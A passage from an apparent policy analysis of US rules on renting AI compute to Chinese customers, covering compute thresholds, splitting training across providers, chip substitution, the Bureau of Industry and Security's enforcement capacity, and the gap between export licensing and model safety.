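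The physical experiments were also much smaller than a real cluster, since none used more than eight chips together. Even a small error rate matters if a provider checks every customer. The classifier built by Rahman and Tajdari mistook about 3 per cent of other jobs for training. If a provider ran it on one job from each of 10,000 customers who were not training anything, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them, but probably no more than one if the provider checked only the 20 largest. It therefore makes sense to check the size of a rental before the type of work.

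### What does a compute threshold measure?

Rules about dangerous models usually count only the operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The November 2026 rule mostly avoids this problem because its threshold applies to both training and running models.

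Such a threshold made more sense when a model's abilities depended almost entirely on its training. Developers now also get better results by letting a finished model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one system but perhaps only 10²⁴ in another that does more computing when it answers. The European threshold would cover only the first system.

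Running a model can easily use more computing than training it. Running takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, compared with six for training, so DeepSeek's V3 has to process about 44 trillion tokens to match its training run. DeepSeek's figures for one day in early 2025 imply that its service processed about 430 billion tokens, excluding input stored from earlier requests. At that rate, the service would use as much computing as V3's training did about every 100 days.

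The boundary between training a model and serving users is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts it towards the successful ones. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, so for long periods the chips do the same work as when serving users. Rahman and Tajdari's list of ordinary training jobs has no separate category for reinforcement learning, which may be harder to recognise.

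Providers could extend customer checks to companies that run models on a large scale. Ansari points out that this differs from checking a few large customers with long training contracts, because the requests are small, numerous and often come from other software. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude far more on users' privacy. Ansari assessed 20 ways of overseeing running models. Fifteen could build on commercial technology already in use, but none was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

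### Spreading the work over several providers

A customer can also divide its work so that no provider sees all of it. Newer training methods make this easier because they let distant sites exchange results less often. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, synchronised once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). That run took about a fiftieth as many operations as training V3. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, the largest runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

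Heim and colleagues think the right threshold would make splitting work among providers very difficult. If a government set the threshold just above the computing that the largest existing models needed, and the next generation needed ten times as much, a developer would have to divide the work among about ten providers or more. Few companies have enough chips to be one of those providers.

BIS's threshold lacks this protection because it is far below the size of a leading cluster. Many providers could supply 750 H100s. A customer could rent that many from each of five providers and have 3,750, which at 40 per cent of full speed would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or three and a half V3 training runs. The customer would lose some of that in coordinating the sites, but would still have far more computing power than the rule was meant to leave unlicensed.

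In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic about catching customers who split their work. But Rahman and Tajdari note that this depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines. Someone also has to compare the providers' records. Competitors have commercial and antitrust reasons not to share customer data with one another, so a government agency is the obvious choice. BIS could require such records as a condition of its licences, but a provider below the threshold may not have a licence.

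### Would customers go elsewhere?

The main objection to restricting rentals is that Chinese customers will switch to Chinese chips or to clouds that Washington cannot control. This is an old worry about chip controls in general. Rhodium Group's *All In*, a report on the October 2023 rules, described American policy as a "big bet" that time and innovation were on the side of the United States, even as China sped up its efforts to replace American technology.

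For the next few years, the supply of Chinese chips will limit how many customers can switch to them. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, Chinese companies rent slightly more computing power than China's own chipmakers have supplied in total. To replace the rentals, those chipmakers would have to more than double their total deliveries, and they already have other customers. IAPS calculates that even at King's lower estimate, rentals would add about 60 per cent to China's advanced AI computing power.

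Chinese hardware has also been more expensive to run. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, performs about 300 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic and draws about 560 kilowatts. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips performs 180 petaflops on about 145 kilowatts, so Huawei's system needs more than twice as much electricity for the same work. But China has plenty of electricity, and the shortage of chips is probably the more serious constraint.

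Customers cannot avoid the rule by moving to a non-American cloud that uses Nvidia chips. A foreign provider could install Huawei's chips instead, but in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break American rules, because their production had probably violated export controls. Providers are more likely to evade the rule by keeping their Nvidia chips and hiding who their customers are.

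The objection gets stronger over a longer period. Each refused rental gives Huawei another potential buyer, and revenue from any sales helps it develop better chips. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* adds that bills like RASA would probably limit innovation in the United States as well. One reply is that Beijing was already pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so Nvidia would have lost those sales even without US controls. Another is that a few years' delay may be worthwhile if AI is advancing quickly. Both replies are reasonable for a temporary control but less convincing for one that might last ten years.

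Buying Nvidia chips may be the easiest substitute for renting them. BIS reportedly lets each Chinese customer buy up to 75,000 H200s, about a hundred times the number at which a rental in Malaysia requires a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that these sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and that the policy is hard to enforce. If BIS refused rentals but approved purchases, it would have less control over the same amount of computing.

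BIS also has to weigh restricting rentals against learning about the customers. If it refuses almost every rental, American officials will learn little about what the customers do next. They would learn more if BIS granted licences with reporting conditions, but it would then be approving computing power for companies it wants to slow down.

### Does BIS have the staff?

BIS is small for this job. Its budget was about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025, and it had fewer than 600 staff to cover all dual-use exports, from machine tools to chemicals. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would cost about 13 times that annual budget. In 2023 one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Malaysia alone now has 55 operating data centres and 117 approved projects.

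Providers would therefore have to do most of the checking, and BIS would audit them. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that companies would need to scrutinize their customers more closely, verify their identities and document individual transactions. Banks already do similar checks, and their experience suggests that the volume of reports could be a problem. In 2023 American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity, far more than investigators could follow up.

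Large rentals are much rarer than suspicious payments. If Chinese companies rented a million H100s in clusters of 5,000, BIS would have 200 arrangements to follow. A few dozen specialists who understood both data-centre records and company ownership in several countries might manage that. Egan and Heim's plan has four parts, one of which is building this kind of capacity in government. But lowering the threshold to catch customers who split their work would quickly increase the number of cases.

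### A licence is not a safety test

Even with enough staff and perfect records, BIS would know how much computing power Chinese companies rent but not whether their models are safe. Suppose a Beijing company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a video-editing tool. In the same building, a British company rents 50,000 and trains a model that turns out to be very good at helping people make pathogens. The licence requirement in section 744.24 depends on who the customer is, so it applies only to the first rental.

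That result makes sense if the aim is to slow China's military, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous model. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation", but treats them as consequences of access by countries of concern. The Senate version of RASA comes closer to a safety rule because its examples of risk include a model that evades human control, but it would still apply only to users connected with four countries.

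The same records could support a safety law. For example, if a developer claimed to have stayed below California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, its cloud provider's bills would show whether that was possible. Heim and colleagues also suggest that a provider could refuse to supply a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Congress would need to pass a statute to require this for American developers. It would probably also have to decide which safety officials could see the records, because ECRA treats licensing information as confidential.

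An agency could use records of this kind to identify which developers to question, but somebody would still have to test the models. The records would also be of little use for a developer with its own data centres unless inspectors could check the figures independently.

Using the same records for safety oversight and export enforcement could make both harder. A safety agency needs developers, including Chinese ones, to admit when a model behaves dangerously. But a company that expects BIS to use those records to cut off its access to chips has a good reason to rent through a front company.

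Heim and colleagues discuss combining export controls with safety by giving a country access to advanced chips only if it adopts agreed standards for overseeing them. Malaysia, for example, could receive chips on condition that its providers applied the same safety checks to every large customer. It would probably ask the United States to impose those checks on American developers too, but ECRA gives BIS no power to impose them on training inside the United States.
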